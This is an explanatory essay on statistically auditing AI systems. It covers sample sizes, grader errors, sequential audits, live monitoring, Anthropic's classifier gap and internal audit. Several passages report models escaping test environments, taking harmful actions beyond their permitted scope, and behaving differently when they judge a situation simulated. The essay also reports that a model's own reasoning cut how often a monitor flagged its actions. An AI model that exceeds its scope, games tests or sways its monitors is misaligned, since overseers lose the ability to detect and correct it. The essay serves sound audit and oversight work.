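The lender's first audit found no violations in 60 conversations. Even if the auditors had picked those conversations at random, which they didn't, that result would have been consistent with 49,000 violations a month. An assistant that misinforms 3,000 customers a month would still produce a clean sample of 1,000 conversations about one time in 20.

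Under this rule, about 300 tests without a failure are enough to show that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Kaur found that seven of eight widely used test suites are large enough for that. Even the largest, with 2,100 items, is too small to show a rate below 1 in 1,000.

Requiring zero violations can also fail a good system. Suppose the lender's ceiling is 1 in 10,000 and it requires 30,000 clean tests. An assistant whose true rate is half the ceiling would pass only 22 per cent of the time. The lender could instead plan to tolerate one violation, but it would then need 47,000 tests, because the bound rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. It must choose the rule before testing, because if the auditors repeated the 30,000-test audit with fresh samples until one came out clean, an assistant exactly at the ceiling would have a 40 per cent chance of passing within ten attempts.

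A bound for all customers can also be nearly useless for a small group. Suppose 20,000 of the month's conversations are with people over 60. A random thousand from the full million will include about 20 of these, and 20 conversations without a violation can't rule out a violation rate of 14 per cent, or 2,800 conversations. If the auditors drew all 1,000 from that group and found no violations, the limit would fall to 60 conversations.

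The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, but auditors often write tests by rephrasing a few questions. If they use 100 questions in ten versions each, the results for different versions of the same question will tend to agree. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,000 tests are equivalent to about 530 independent ones, and the upper bound becomes 5,700 violations a month. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, but more exact methods also give a looser bound than the rule of three.

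Auditors must also be clear about what counts as one test. Kaur cites a document in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts to an older model, Claude 2, had produced a reply judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers had collected five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the document did not include the number of harmful replies. Users would care about that number because they receive individual replies.

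### Graders that miss violations

At five minutes each, 300,000 conversations would take 25,000 hours to read. The lender would almost certainly use a language model as the grader, and the grader will make mistakes. Suppose it misses 20 per cent of violations. The auditors then detect violations at a rate of only 0.8*p*, and the rule of three applies to that lower rate:

0.8*p* ≈ 3/*n*, so *p* ≈ 3.75/*n*

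A thousand tests that find no violations are now consistent with up to 3,750 violations a month instead of 3,000, and supporting a maximum rate of 1 in 100,000 requires about 375,000 such tests.

The lender could estimate the miss rate by planting violations, but this estimate is uncertain too. If the grader catches 40 of 50 planted violations, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 68 per cent, which would raise 3,750 to about 4,400. The planted violations must also resemble real ones. A grader that compares figures with the price list may catch every misquoted fee but never detect a discouraging tone. Its miss rate for discouragement would then be 100 per cent, and no number of clean results could show that such violations are rare.

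The system under test can also influence the grader. Anthropic ran one of its language-model monitors on the recording of the Mythos 5 incident to look for dangerous actions, and it flagged about 1 per cent of the actions. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's written reasoning, which kept describing the environment as simulated, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. The lender's grader should therefore probably see the reply and the price list, but not the assistant's explanation of why the reply is correct.

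Anthropic's researchers trust comparisons between two conditions, scored by the same grader, more than any single absolute rate. A grader that is too lenient may be equally lenient in both conditions, so the comparison can still be valid. A ceiling on the violation rate does not have this protection because it is an absolute figure.

### Tests that do not resemble real use

The rule of three applies to operational inputs, the ones a system receives in real use, only if the auditors drew their tests from those inputs or can show that the two are alike. Suppose the assistant misstates loan terms whenever a customer mixes English with another language. Such messages make up 1 in 10,000 of the lender's test questions but 1 in 20 of its real conversations. A random sample of 1,000 test questions has about a 90 per cent chance of including none of them. If it includes none, the auditors would report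 that there are probably fewer than 3,000 violations a month, when there are 50,000.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves that cleverer analysis of the same results cannot solve this problem. The proof compares two systems that behave identically except on certain inputs that are rare in testing. At the lender, one assistant would handle mixed-language messages perfectly and the other would get every one wrong. If the test includes no mixed-language messages, the two assistants produce the same results, so the auditors must give the same estimate for both. The true figures are zero and 50,000 violations a month, so any single estimate is wrong by at least 25,000 for one of the assistants.

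Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers tested mostly in good weather and sold to someone who lives where it snows. If snow appears in a fraction *ε* of random tests, it takes about 3/*ε* tests to have a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once. For the mixed-language messages, that is again 30,000 tests. A lender that already suspected the problem could find it by writing ten such messages.

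Kaur tried to measure how much published tests differ from ordinary use by comparing two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real messages. This doesn't make them bad tests, because they are meant to imitate people who misuse a system, and Kaur had no large collection of real attacks to compare them with. But a clean result on these prompts gives little basis for estimating how often a system commits violations when serving ordinary customers.

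Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

The lender can avoid much of this problem by drawing a random sample from its stored conversations. These contain the customers' own wording, long digressions and failed look-ups, and the assistant wrote its replies when nobody was testing it. The resulting bound is valid for the month sampled. By the next month, the lender may have launched a new loan or its supplier may have updated the model, so the lender also needs checks on live use.

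### Anthropic's review of 141,006 evaluation runs

Anthropic's search for the security incidents shows how hard it is to find rare events by sampling. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Each run was one attempt at an exercise. In the exercises that led to the incidents, the model's task was to break into a fictional organisation's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information, and it ran without the safeguards used in the public versions.

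The review found three incidents in which a model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. One incident involved four runs against the same target, so six runs were affected in total, or about 1 in 23,500.

If auditors had instead drawn *n* of the *N* runs at random, the chance of missing all six affected runs would have been about (1 − *n*/*N*)^6. A sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including at least one affected run. For a 95 per cent chance, the auditors would have needed about 55,400 runs, or 39 per cent of the total. If each incident had been a single run, a sample of 1,000 would have had about a 2 per cent chance, and a 95 per cent chance would have required about 89,000 runs.

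Finding one affected run is also easier than finding every incident. A sample of 55,400 runs would have had only about a 13 per cent chance of including all three incidents, because two of them each occurred in only one run. The calculation also assumes that reviewers would recognise an incident. The affected runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, and the model took nearly 1,900 actions in one of them.

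Anthropic found the incidents because it knew to look for evidence that a supposedly isolated machine had reached the internet. A targeted search like this is the right way to establish whether something happened, and works much better than checking records at random. But auditors can't use it alone to estimate how often the event happens elsewhere.

The first search was also incomplete. In August, while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, Anthropic noticed that it had overlooked a set of runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident from January. No sample of the original 141,006 runs, however large, could have revealed this incident, because its run was not among them. Auditors at AstraZeneca faced a similar limit when the company had no full inventory of its AI systems. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.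 Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had selected for signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

In a letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that the company had not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation the original total of 141,006 runs covered. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the rate of 1 in 23,500 is typical of security tests or an average over many harmless exercises and a few dangerous ones.

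For later experiments, Anthropic built a simulated exercise with features of the incidents, including a task that the model could solve only by exceeding its permitted scope. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so 31 and 33 per cent of the time. These rates are probably inflated, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and whenever the models acted harmfully they had described at least part of the situation as fake. Still, the results suggest that a model can look almost perfectly safe on average across a large collection of tests and fail most of the time in one situation. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

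### The proof that no finite audit is complete

Some researchers argue that testing cannot establish safety even in principle. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, gives a short proof that for any finite set of tests, some system passes them all and is still catastrophically unsafe:

1. A finite set of tests covers a finite set of inputs.
2. The possible inputs are infinite, or at least far too many to test, so some input *x*\* is not among those tested.
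3. Imagine a system that behaves safely on every input except *x*\*, where it does something catastrophic.
4. This system passes every test and is unsafe.

Yao adds that any reasonably flexible AI system could behave this way, because it would only need to tell *x*\* apart from the tested inputs. Adding *x*\* to the tests doesn't help, since the same argument then applies to another untested input.

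The proof is sound, but it shows only that a dangerous system could pass the tests, not that the lender's assistant is such a system or that it would fail often. If customers send *x*\* once in a billion conversations, the assistant will receive it about once in 83 years. The same proof would apply to an ordinary computer program that accepts enough different inputs, and people rely on many such programs.

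In the proof, the tests come first and the imagined system is designed around them. If the lender instead fixes the assistant before the auditors draw *n* tests at random from operational inputs, an assistant with violation rate *p* escapes detection with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, even if its designer wanted to deceive them. The rule of three therefore still applies in that case. The proof does give auditors a good reason to keep their tests secret and to change them, because a supplier who knew the tests could train a model to pass them.

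Yao argues that average behaviour is the wrong standard for very capable AI, even if worst cases are rare. Such systems may seek out unusual situations or behave well in testing and badly elsewhere, and one failure could be irreversible.

The strength of this reply depends on the harm. When the assistant misquotes a fee, the lender can correct the mistake and compensate the customer, so it makes sense to ask how often this happens. But the rate can change quickly if people look for failures on purpose. A customer might discover a sentence that makes the assistant promise to waive a fee, and post it online. An input that nobody used in June could then appear in thousands of conversations in July, and a random sample from June would not have included it.

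For catastrophic harms, Yao suggests that society will demand a failure rate of one in a billion or less. The rule of three would then require three billion tests without a failure, equal to 250 years of the lender's conversations. Kaur reaches a similar practical conclusion without the impossibility proof, arguing that below a certain failure rate no feasible set of tests can certify safety, and that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of larger test sets.

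A company could instead limit what the system can do. If the lender's assistant could only choose from 200 approved replies, staff could check each one for misstated terms. The assistant might still give an accurate reply that didn't answer the customer's question, but it could no longer invent a fee. Yao lists restricting a system's capabilities as one way forward, and for many business uses it may cost less than a very large audit.

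### Sequential and adaptive audits

Fixing the number of tests in advance can waste effort. If the lender plans 30,000 tests to check that the violation rate is at most 1 in 10,000 and finds five violations in the first 2,000, it has no reason to continue. In a sequential audit, the auditors examine results as they arrive and stop when the evidence is strong enough. In an adaptive audit, they also use earlier results to choose what to test next.

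Both practices invalidate ordinary statistical tests, which assume that the auditors settled the plan beforehand. An auditor who repeats a standard test as data come in and stops at the first significant result will eventually find one, even if nothing is wrong.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, solve this problem by treating the audit as a series of bets. Suppose the lender claims that the assistant answers correctly at least 90 per cent of the time for every sizeable group of customers. An auditor suspects that for some group the figure is only 70 per cent, and starts with a stake of 1. The simplest of their methods multiplies the stake after each answer by the ratio of the two probabilities:

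- after a wrong answer, by 0.3/0.1 = 3
- after a right answer, by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78

If the true figure is exactly 90 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78, or 1, so the auditor cannot expect to profit. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor may choose each question based on earlier answers, check the stake after every answer, and stop at any time. If five of the first 14 answers are wrong, the stake reaches about 25, and the auditor can reject the lender's claim with an error risk of at most 5 per cent. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, such audits sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations.

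Passing such an audit is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues set up a second series of bets against the auditor's claim that their strategy will find a group on which the system performs badly. If these bets succeed, the system passes this audit. A pass shows that the system performs well for every sizeable group only if the auditor's strategy would eventually have found a bad group if one existed. They therefore warn against broad claims of robustness after an audit by a weak auditor. Because the auditor deliberately looks for difficult cases, the results also can't be used to estimate average performance.

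The rule of three also applies to sequential methods. If an assistant breaks a limit in 1 of every 10,000 conversations on average, a run of 10,000 conversations will contain no failures 37 per cent of the time. Any method that accepted such a run as proof of a lower rate would therefore be wrong at least 37 per cent of the time for that assistant. Sequential methods reduce the number of tests needed by detecting large problems early and by concentrating on groups where failures are common.

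Regulators ask whether the difference between two groups' credit approval rates is within a legal tolerance. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) applies sequential testing to this question. After each new decision, the auditor finds the best explanation of the results in which the lender complies and the best one in which it doesn't, then compares how well they fit. The audit ends when one explanation fits sufficiently better than the other or the budget runs out.

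Audits often ended without an answer when the true difference was close to the tolerance. This is hard to avoid because the number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two. With a tolerance of five percentage points and approval rates near 50 per cent, a conventional test would need roughly 300 applicants per group to detect a true difference of 15 points, but about 31,000 to detect one of six points. An auditor who cannot test enough cases should report that the result is inconclusive. Pitsiorlas and colleagues state that their stopping thresholds are working rules without an exact guarantee on the error rate, so their method offers less protection than the betting method if an auditor needs to defend a finding in court.

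Choosing informative cases can reduce the number of queries even further. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) estimated how much better a system distinguishes toxic from harmless comments for some social groups than for others. Their program trains two imitations of the system. Both are consistent with the system's answers so far, but one makes the unfairness as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible. The program then queries the real system on the texts where the imitations disagree most. It needed 144 queries to bring the average error on the fairness measure below 0.02, compared with 5,956 for random sampling within groups.

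The researchers had deliberately made that system very biased. For a commercial model that matched biographies to professions, the advantage was smaller, at 340 queries against 1,748. The program also needs the correct answer and the group membership for every text it might use. A lender would seldom have these for its conversations, because someone would first have to decide which replies were discouraging and find out the customers' ages.

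Red teaming is adaptive too, but as Hartmann and colleagues note, it finds failures without estimating how common they are. Kaur explains how to judge an attack that finds nothing. Suppose a team's campaigns succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of safe ones. If a campaign fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If the team's campaigns instead succeed against 85 per cent of safe systems, a failed campaign lowers the odds by only a third. The whole campaign counts as one test, however many questions the attackers ask, because each question builds on the last.

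The lender could measure its own team's success rate by planting faults in a few of the versions of the assistant it gives the team to attack. If the team missed the faults in most of those versions, its failure to break the real assistant would be very weak evidence that the real one has no faults.

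## Monitoring between audits and gaps in the records

The lender can rely on a clean June result in July only if the assistant, its customers and the rules have stayed much the same, and the lender controls only some of these.

### Why audit results go out of date

The lender rents its language model from a supplier, which can change the model or a safeguard around it without any action by the lender. For example, after launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic retrained the model's biology classifier, a program that decides which messages to allow and which to block, so that it would block far fewer harmless questions about biology. If a company had tested its own Fable 5 product at launch and recorded which questions the classifier blocked, that record was now outdated.

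The information an assistant looks up can change even faster. TVS Supply Chain Solutions, a logistics company, built an assistant called Sidekick that answers employees' questions from company documents and code. *TVS Sidekick* (Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system fetches this material again every hour. The same model with the same instructions can therefore answer the same question differently in the afternoon than in the morning.

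Users change too. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that people adapt their behaviour to a system's outputs and find unplanned uses for it. Its example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016 that users quickly taught to post offensive messages. A less dramatic change could happen at the lender. If a budgeting website recommended the assistant as a free debt adviser, people who have fallen behind on their payments might account for a fifth of its conversations within a month, though the June sample contained hardly any of them.

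Audit criteria can change even if the system and its users stay the same. Anthropic assesses its models against its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and Anthropic (2026) lists three new versions that took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Mowshowitz notes in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* that the threshold for novel biological weapons now depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, and leaves out other ways it could help. Anyone comparing an assessment from February with one from August has to check whether the model or the threshold changed.

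### Annual, quarterly, event-triggered and continuous audits

Suppose an update from the supplier makes the assistant misstate a loan term in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, or 1,000 conversations a month. If the update is equally likely to arrive on any day, the average wait for the next scheduled audit is half the interval between audits. The table assumes that each audit covers enough conversations for the problem to be detected. In the last row, an automated monitor checks 1 per cent of conversations as they happen and detects 80 per cent of the violations among them.

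| When the lender checks | Average delay | Customers misinformed by then | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 6 months | 6,000 | Problems that come and go between audits |
| Once a quarter | 6 weeks | 1,500 | Shorter problems of the same kind |
| Two days after each known change | 2 days | About 70 | Changes that nobody knows about |
| Continuously | 4 days | 125 | Violations the monitor cannot recognise |

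Auditing more often on the same budget makes each audit less precise. If the lender can read 30,000 conversations a year, one clean annual sample supports a ceiling of 100 violations a month. Splitting the work into four audits of 7,500 conversations raises the ceiling from each clean sample to 400, and splitting it into twelve raises it to 1,200. The lender could recover the precision by pooling the samples, but only by assuming that nothing changed during the year, and it audited more often because something might change.

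An event-triggered audit is the best value when the lender hears about the event. Reasonable triggers include a new model version, an edit to the assistant's instructions, a new loan product and a jump in complaints. The lender can require its supplier to announce changes, and if the supplier offers fixed versions, the lender can stay on one until it has tested the next. It could also ask the assistant the same 200 questions every morning and compare the answers with the previous day's. A sudden difference would suggest that somebody had made a change, announced or not.

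Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how well different audit intervals work for AI systems, so organisations have to choose by reasoning of this sort. Anthropic combines several intervals. According to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company publishes a system card, a document describing a model's tests and behaviour, with each release. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, and has started to issue separate reports on model behaviour more often. The risk reports still lag behind events, as the one published on 14 August 2026 covers only the period up to 15 July.

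### Auditing as statistical monitoring

Vadlamani and colleagues would go further and make live monitoring the core of an audit, treating auditing as "a statistical problem of monitoring constraint violations under uncertainty". A constraint is a required property that the auditors have stated precisely enough to measure, such as "at most 1 in 10,000 conversations misstates a loan term". The auditors continually estimate how often the live system breaks the constraint and how uncertain that estimate is. The organisation corrects the system when the risk of a breach becomes too high.

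Monitoring would give the lender's board an estimate such as "between 2 and 9 violations per 100,000 conversations over the past four weeks, and probably rising", instead of an ordinary audit finding such as "conforms, June 2026". The estimate is closer to what the board wants to know, and it goes out of date less easily because new conversations keep updating it.

The approach needs a way to tell whether each output was right, and in live use that information can arrive late or never. The lender can check quoted fees against its price list. But if a separate tool rejects loan applicants it predicts will default, nobody finds out whether they would have repaid, so the lender can't directly count its wrong refusals. Among accepted applicants, some defaults take years to appear.

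Writing the constraint is also hard. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that regulators have provided some definitions of fairness, such as the four-fifths rule, while much work on AI safety still relies on people recognising unsafe behaviour when they see it. A monitor could track the lender's impact ratio daily, but managers would have to decide what to do about reminders to 68-year-olds before it could track "discouragement".

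The statistics also need care because the simplest formulas assume that cases are independent and come from one unchanging source. The paper cites Conformal Fairness, a method meant for live data that break this assumption. But the paper is a proposal with a list of open problems, and does not test whether such monitoring keeps violations down.

They also point out that a problem in a live system needs a quick correction, which rules out retraining the whole model. If its estimate of misquoted fees rose sharply, the lender could stop the assistant from quoting fees and have it link to the price list until engineers found the cause.

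### What TVS measured

TVS was working towards ISO/IEC 42001 when Reyero Lobo and colleagues described its assistant in 2025. The company already ran management systems for information security, quality and other matters. It compared their requirements with those of the new standard and found that monitoring and measurement needed work.

The monitoring system it was building recorded the number of messages and users, the average response time and the average number of messages per session. The system also broke usage down by department, job title, user and type of question. Managers can use these figures to see whether staff use the assistant and whether it is slow. None of the figures counts wrong answers, leaks of confidential information or unfair treatment.

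Some of the figures are ambiguous even as measures of usefulness. If the average session grows from three messages to six, employees may be finding more uses for the assistant, or they may be rephrasing a question because the first answer was unhelpful. Someone would have to read a few sessions to find out.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues call these indicators a starting point for measures of performance and safety, and TVS did not present them as proof of safety. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also mention channels for staff to report incidents. The system saves each question and answer, so the company had records from which it could count violations. But clause 9.1 lets the organisation choose what to measure, so it did not require the company to count them.

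### How much a monitor finds

Suppose the lender does count violations, and that its assistant has become very reliable, misstating a loan term in only 1 of 100,000 conversations. That is ten a month. The monitor reads 1 per cent of conversations and catches 80 per cent of the violations in them, so the expected number it finds is:

conversations × share read × violation rate × share caught = 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.00001 × 0.8 = 0.08 a month

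The monitor would find about one of the 120 violations each year, and it has a 38 per cent chance of finding none in a given year. If it finds none, the rule of three, adjusted for the violations it misses, would still give an upper limit of about 31 violations a month.

The monitor also raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless conversations it reads, it will raise about 100 false alarms a month, or 1,250 for every real violation. At five minutes each, a month's alarms take just over eight hours to check, which is manageable. The greater risk is that a reviewer who has dismissed 1,000 alarms in a row will dismiss the real one too.

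Managers who look only at the number of alarms could miss even a large rise in violations. If the violation rate rose a hundredfold, to 1 in 1,000, the monitor would catch about eight violations a month and the total would go from roughly 100 alarms to 108. Chance alone often moves a count of 100 up or down by ten, so the increase would be almost invisible on a chart of monthly totals. The eight real violations would be obvious to somebody who read the alarms.

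A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the violations in a 1 per cent sample gives early warning of common faults but little information about rare ones. On average, it catches one in every 125 violations, whatever the violation rate. The first catch therefore takes about four days if there are 1,000 violations a month, and about a year if there are ten.

If the monitor read every conversation, it would find eight violations a month instead of 0.08, but it would also raise 10,000 false alarms, which would take more than 800 hours to check. The usual solution is to add another automated filter between the monitor and the human reviewers.

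Anthropic does this when it monitors its own staff's use of Claude. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes from its August report, monitors check all of some kinds of traffic and samples of others, including 25 per cent of potentially consequential actions by the most common coding agents and 0.2 per cent of certain other traffic. Further filters remove common false alarms, and researchers read about 50 records a week. The filters cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but they also discarded many real problems, and in two cases most of them.

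With the same reduction, the lender's 10,000 false alarms would fall to about 54. Even if the filter discarded 60 per cent of the real violations, about three a month would still reach a reviewer. That is 38 a year instead of one, for about half the human work. Mowshowitz worries that such losses may follow a pattern. A recurring problem will eventually reach reviewers if the filter discards cases at random, but they may never see an example if it always discards that kind of problem.

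The lender could also focus the monitor on the conversations most likely to contain misstatements. If half of all misstatements occur in the 2 per cent of conversations that mention early repayment, reading only those 20,000 conversations would find four violations a month, with 200 false alarms. The monitor should still read a random sample of the others. Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for leaving out steps in which a model uses no tools, on the theory that these cannot be dangerous. He argues that a system can misbehave undetected in situations where nobody watches it. After its security incidents, Anthropic extended the monitoring to most other internal work by its AI agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

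### Anthropic's classifier gap

This arithmetic holds only if the monitor receives every conversation it is supposed to read, and for eleven months one of Anthropic's most important safeguards did not receive them all.

In May 2025 Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers meant to block help with making biological weapons. Its report on these safeguards also describes access controls and offline monitoring, which examines conversations afterwards. In the report, Anthropic committed to keep checking whether the safeguards were sufficient and whether the report's main points still held.

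Anthropic disclosed the failure in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the second of its regular assessments of catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their replies. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors had no screening that could have stopped someone seeking help with a weapon.

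The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". An auditor who opened the log of blocked conversations would have found no entries from these platforms, just as if the contractors had never asked anything dangerous.

Anthropic had kept the raw transcripts, so it could search them later. It had Claude Sonnet 5 examine everything people had typed on the platforms during the period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the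 gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The result is reassuring about the 62 transcripts, but less so about the red teaming. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 a person planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That role would have given them a ready excuse for asking about weapons. If none of the 30 red-teaming transcripts was concerning, as many as 34 of the 378 still could have been, at 95 per cent confidence. Reading the other 348 would have shown whether any were, but only among the transcripts the model had marked. The model may have missed others, and The Next Web does not give its miss rate.

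The Next Web also does not report how Anthropic discovered the gap. An outside tip in April 2026 concerned a different failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that gives a program access to a model, and had used models outside their assigned work. One of those models, Claude Mythos Preview, was exposed this way for about two weeks without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but this route to the models had been open for several weeks.

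### The two Risk Reports

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, when the classifiers had been off on these platforms for about nine months. It rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low. The August report raises that February rating to low, explaining that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also attributes the change to the disclosure of the gap.

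Most news coverage was about a different rating. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions, from very low to low. The company attributed the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents and the uncertainty they created, not to the classifier gap.

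The February assessment failed because of its scope. Among other evidence, Anthropic considered universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of questions and are a sensible way to judge how well a classifier resists attack. But the feedback platforms had no working classifier, so contractors there did not need a jailbreak, and more evidence about jailbreaks would not have revealed that problem.

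Outside reviewers who read only the report would have had little chance of noticing either. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered the August report's section on misalignment and relied solely on Anthropic's report. Neither review covered the section on biological weapons, but relying on the report alone would have worked poorly there, since a reader can't check a platform that the report omits.

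It is better to compare the report with the company's internal records. Anthropic tried this for the August section on misalignment by giving Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asking whether the draft omitted or misrepresented anything. After 24 minutes, the model found the section largely faithful but "more reassuring than the full record supports" in one part. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. A model from the company under review is not an ideal reviewer, but it could check for omissions using records that outside readers could not see.

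Self-review therefore has a mixed record. Anthropic's own assessment missed a gap covering 133 million exchanges and gave a rating that the company later withdrew. Anthropic also searched the transcripts, corrected the rating and told the public, partly to prompt other developers to look for the same fault. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards. A company that discloses such a failure should not be considered less safe than one that has never looked for one.

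Anthropic concludes that there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us" beyond those in the disclosure. This is the right inference, because a setting that silently turns off a control and its log could exist elsewhere. Until somebody checks, the records of a platform with such a setting look the same as those of a platform without problems.

### Checking that the records are complete

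Missing records can undermine an otherwise good sample. Suppose 5 per cent of the month's conversations take place in the lender's phone app, which never sends them to the log. The auditors draw 30,000 conversations at random from the log and find no violations. That result supports an upper limit of 95 violations among the 950,000 logged conversations, but it sets no limit for the 50,000 unlogged ones, so the true total could be as high as 50,095.

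To find conversations missing from the log, the auditors have to start from a record outside it, because a larger sample from the log would not reveal them. The supplier's invoice might show that the lender paid for one million conversations, while the log contains 950,000. Or the auditors could pick 100 conversations from the phone company's or web server's records and look for each one in the log. If 5 per cent were missing, the auditors would have a 99 per cent chance of discovering at least one.

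The auditors should also check that the controls record their checks even when they find nothing wrong. Because the lender's filter logs every reply it checks, the auditors can compare the number of checks with the number of replies. If it logged only the errors it stopped, an empty log could mean either that the assistant made no errors or that someone had switched the filter off.

The most direct test is to plant a violation on every route to the assistant, such as the website, the app, branch staff's screens and the engineers' trial system, and check whether each one triggers an alert. One harmful test question on a contractor platform in June 2025 would probably have exposed Anthropic's gap ten months earlier. But the platform would have had to be on the list of places to test, and the February report left it out. Auditors can build a more reliable list from invoices, access permissions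 and network traffic than from managers' memories.

Making dangerous settings harder to use by mistake also helps. Anthropic is building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards. The equivalent at the lender would be a filter that nobody can switch off without a second person's approval and that switches back on automatically after a day.

The law gives companies only a limited incentive to find such gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that duties to report a serious incident begin when a company knows about it. A lender whose phone app bypasses the log may therefore have no duty to report, even if it has misinformed many customers.

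## Independence and access of internal and external auditors

An auditor will report that the lender's phone app bypasses the log only if they can examine the app's traffic and are willing to deliver bad news. Access usually depends on the audited organisation, and willingness depends largely on how much the auditor could lose by reporting a problem. It is hard to get both, because employees have the most access but also the most to lose, and outsiders whom nobody at the lender can punish usually have the least access.

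### Independence, objectivity and competence

Independent auditors report to someone other than the managers they examine and do not rely on those managers for pay or future work. They can also publish their findings, or at least take them to the board, without the managers' permission.

Objectivity means having no stake in the finding. Suppose an auditor at the lender designed the rate filter last year, before joining the audit department. Even if this auditor now reports to the board and has a secure salary, they would find it awkward to conclude that the filter is useless. A colleague who had nothing to do with the filter could judge it objectively, but would lack independence if the head of the product team set their bonus.

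An independent and objective auditor may still lack competence. One who reads only English, for example, will probably approve a mixed-language reply that misstates a fee. The lender can plant errors to tell incompetence from a lack of independence. If an auditor spots 18 of 20 planted errors in a private exercise but reports only nine of 20 similar ones to the head of consumer loans, a lack of skill probably doesn't explain the difference.

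ISO/IEC 42001 does not guarantee auditors' independence, because audit results need only reach the relevant managers. A lender's auditors could therefore report to the executive who runs its AI assistant.

### Schuett's case for internal audit at frontier AI developers

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that companies building the most capable AI models should have the kind of audit department that banks have. He uses "internal audit" narrowly, to mean a team that evaluates a company's risk management, controls and governance, is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. The term would not cover an engineer who checks a colleague's test results.

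He argues that boards know little because non-executive directors work part-time and rely on information from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. In a company with a chief risk officer, that officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far it can trust that account, for example by reporting that the method for estimating the risks is flawed.

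Schuett expects internal auditors to find weaknesses in a developer's safety tests. The developer may never have tested for a dangerous ability, or its laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The people who build a model often also evaluate it during training, and since they want to release it, they may play down a worrying result. Auditors could question how the developer chooses its tests and sit in on discussions of the results.

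Auditors could also check whether a developer keeps its promises. Several companies have committed to pause development if their safeguards are inadequate for a model's abilities. Because a pause would be extremely costly, staff have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate.

Internal auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers. An engineer who believes a research lead is hiding a problem may trust a department the lead does not control, and can give it confidential details without disclosing them outside the company.

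Schuett admits that internal audit would cause friction and might delay a release by weeks or months, although he thinks such a delay could benefit the developer as well as society. He also admits that the benefits depend on the auditors, and few people know both auditing and advanced AI. He suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing.

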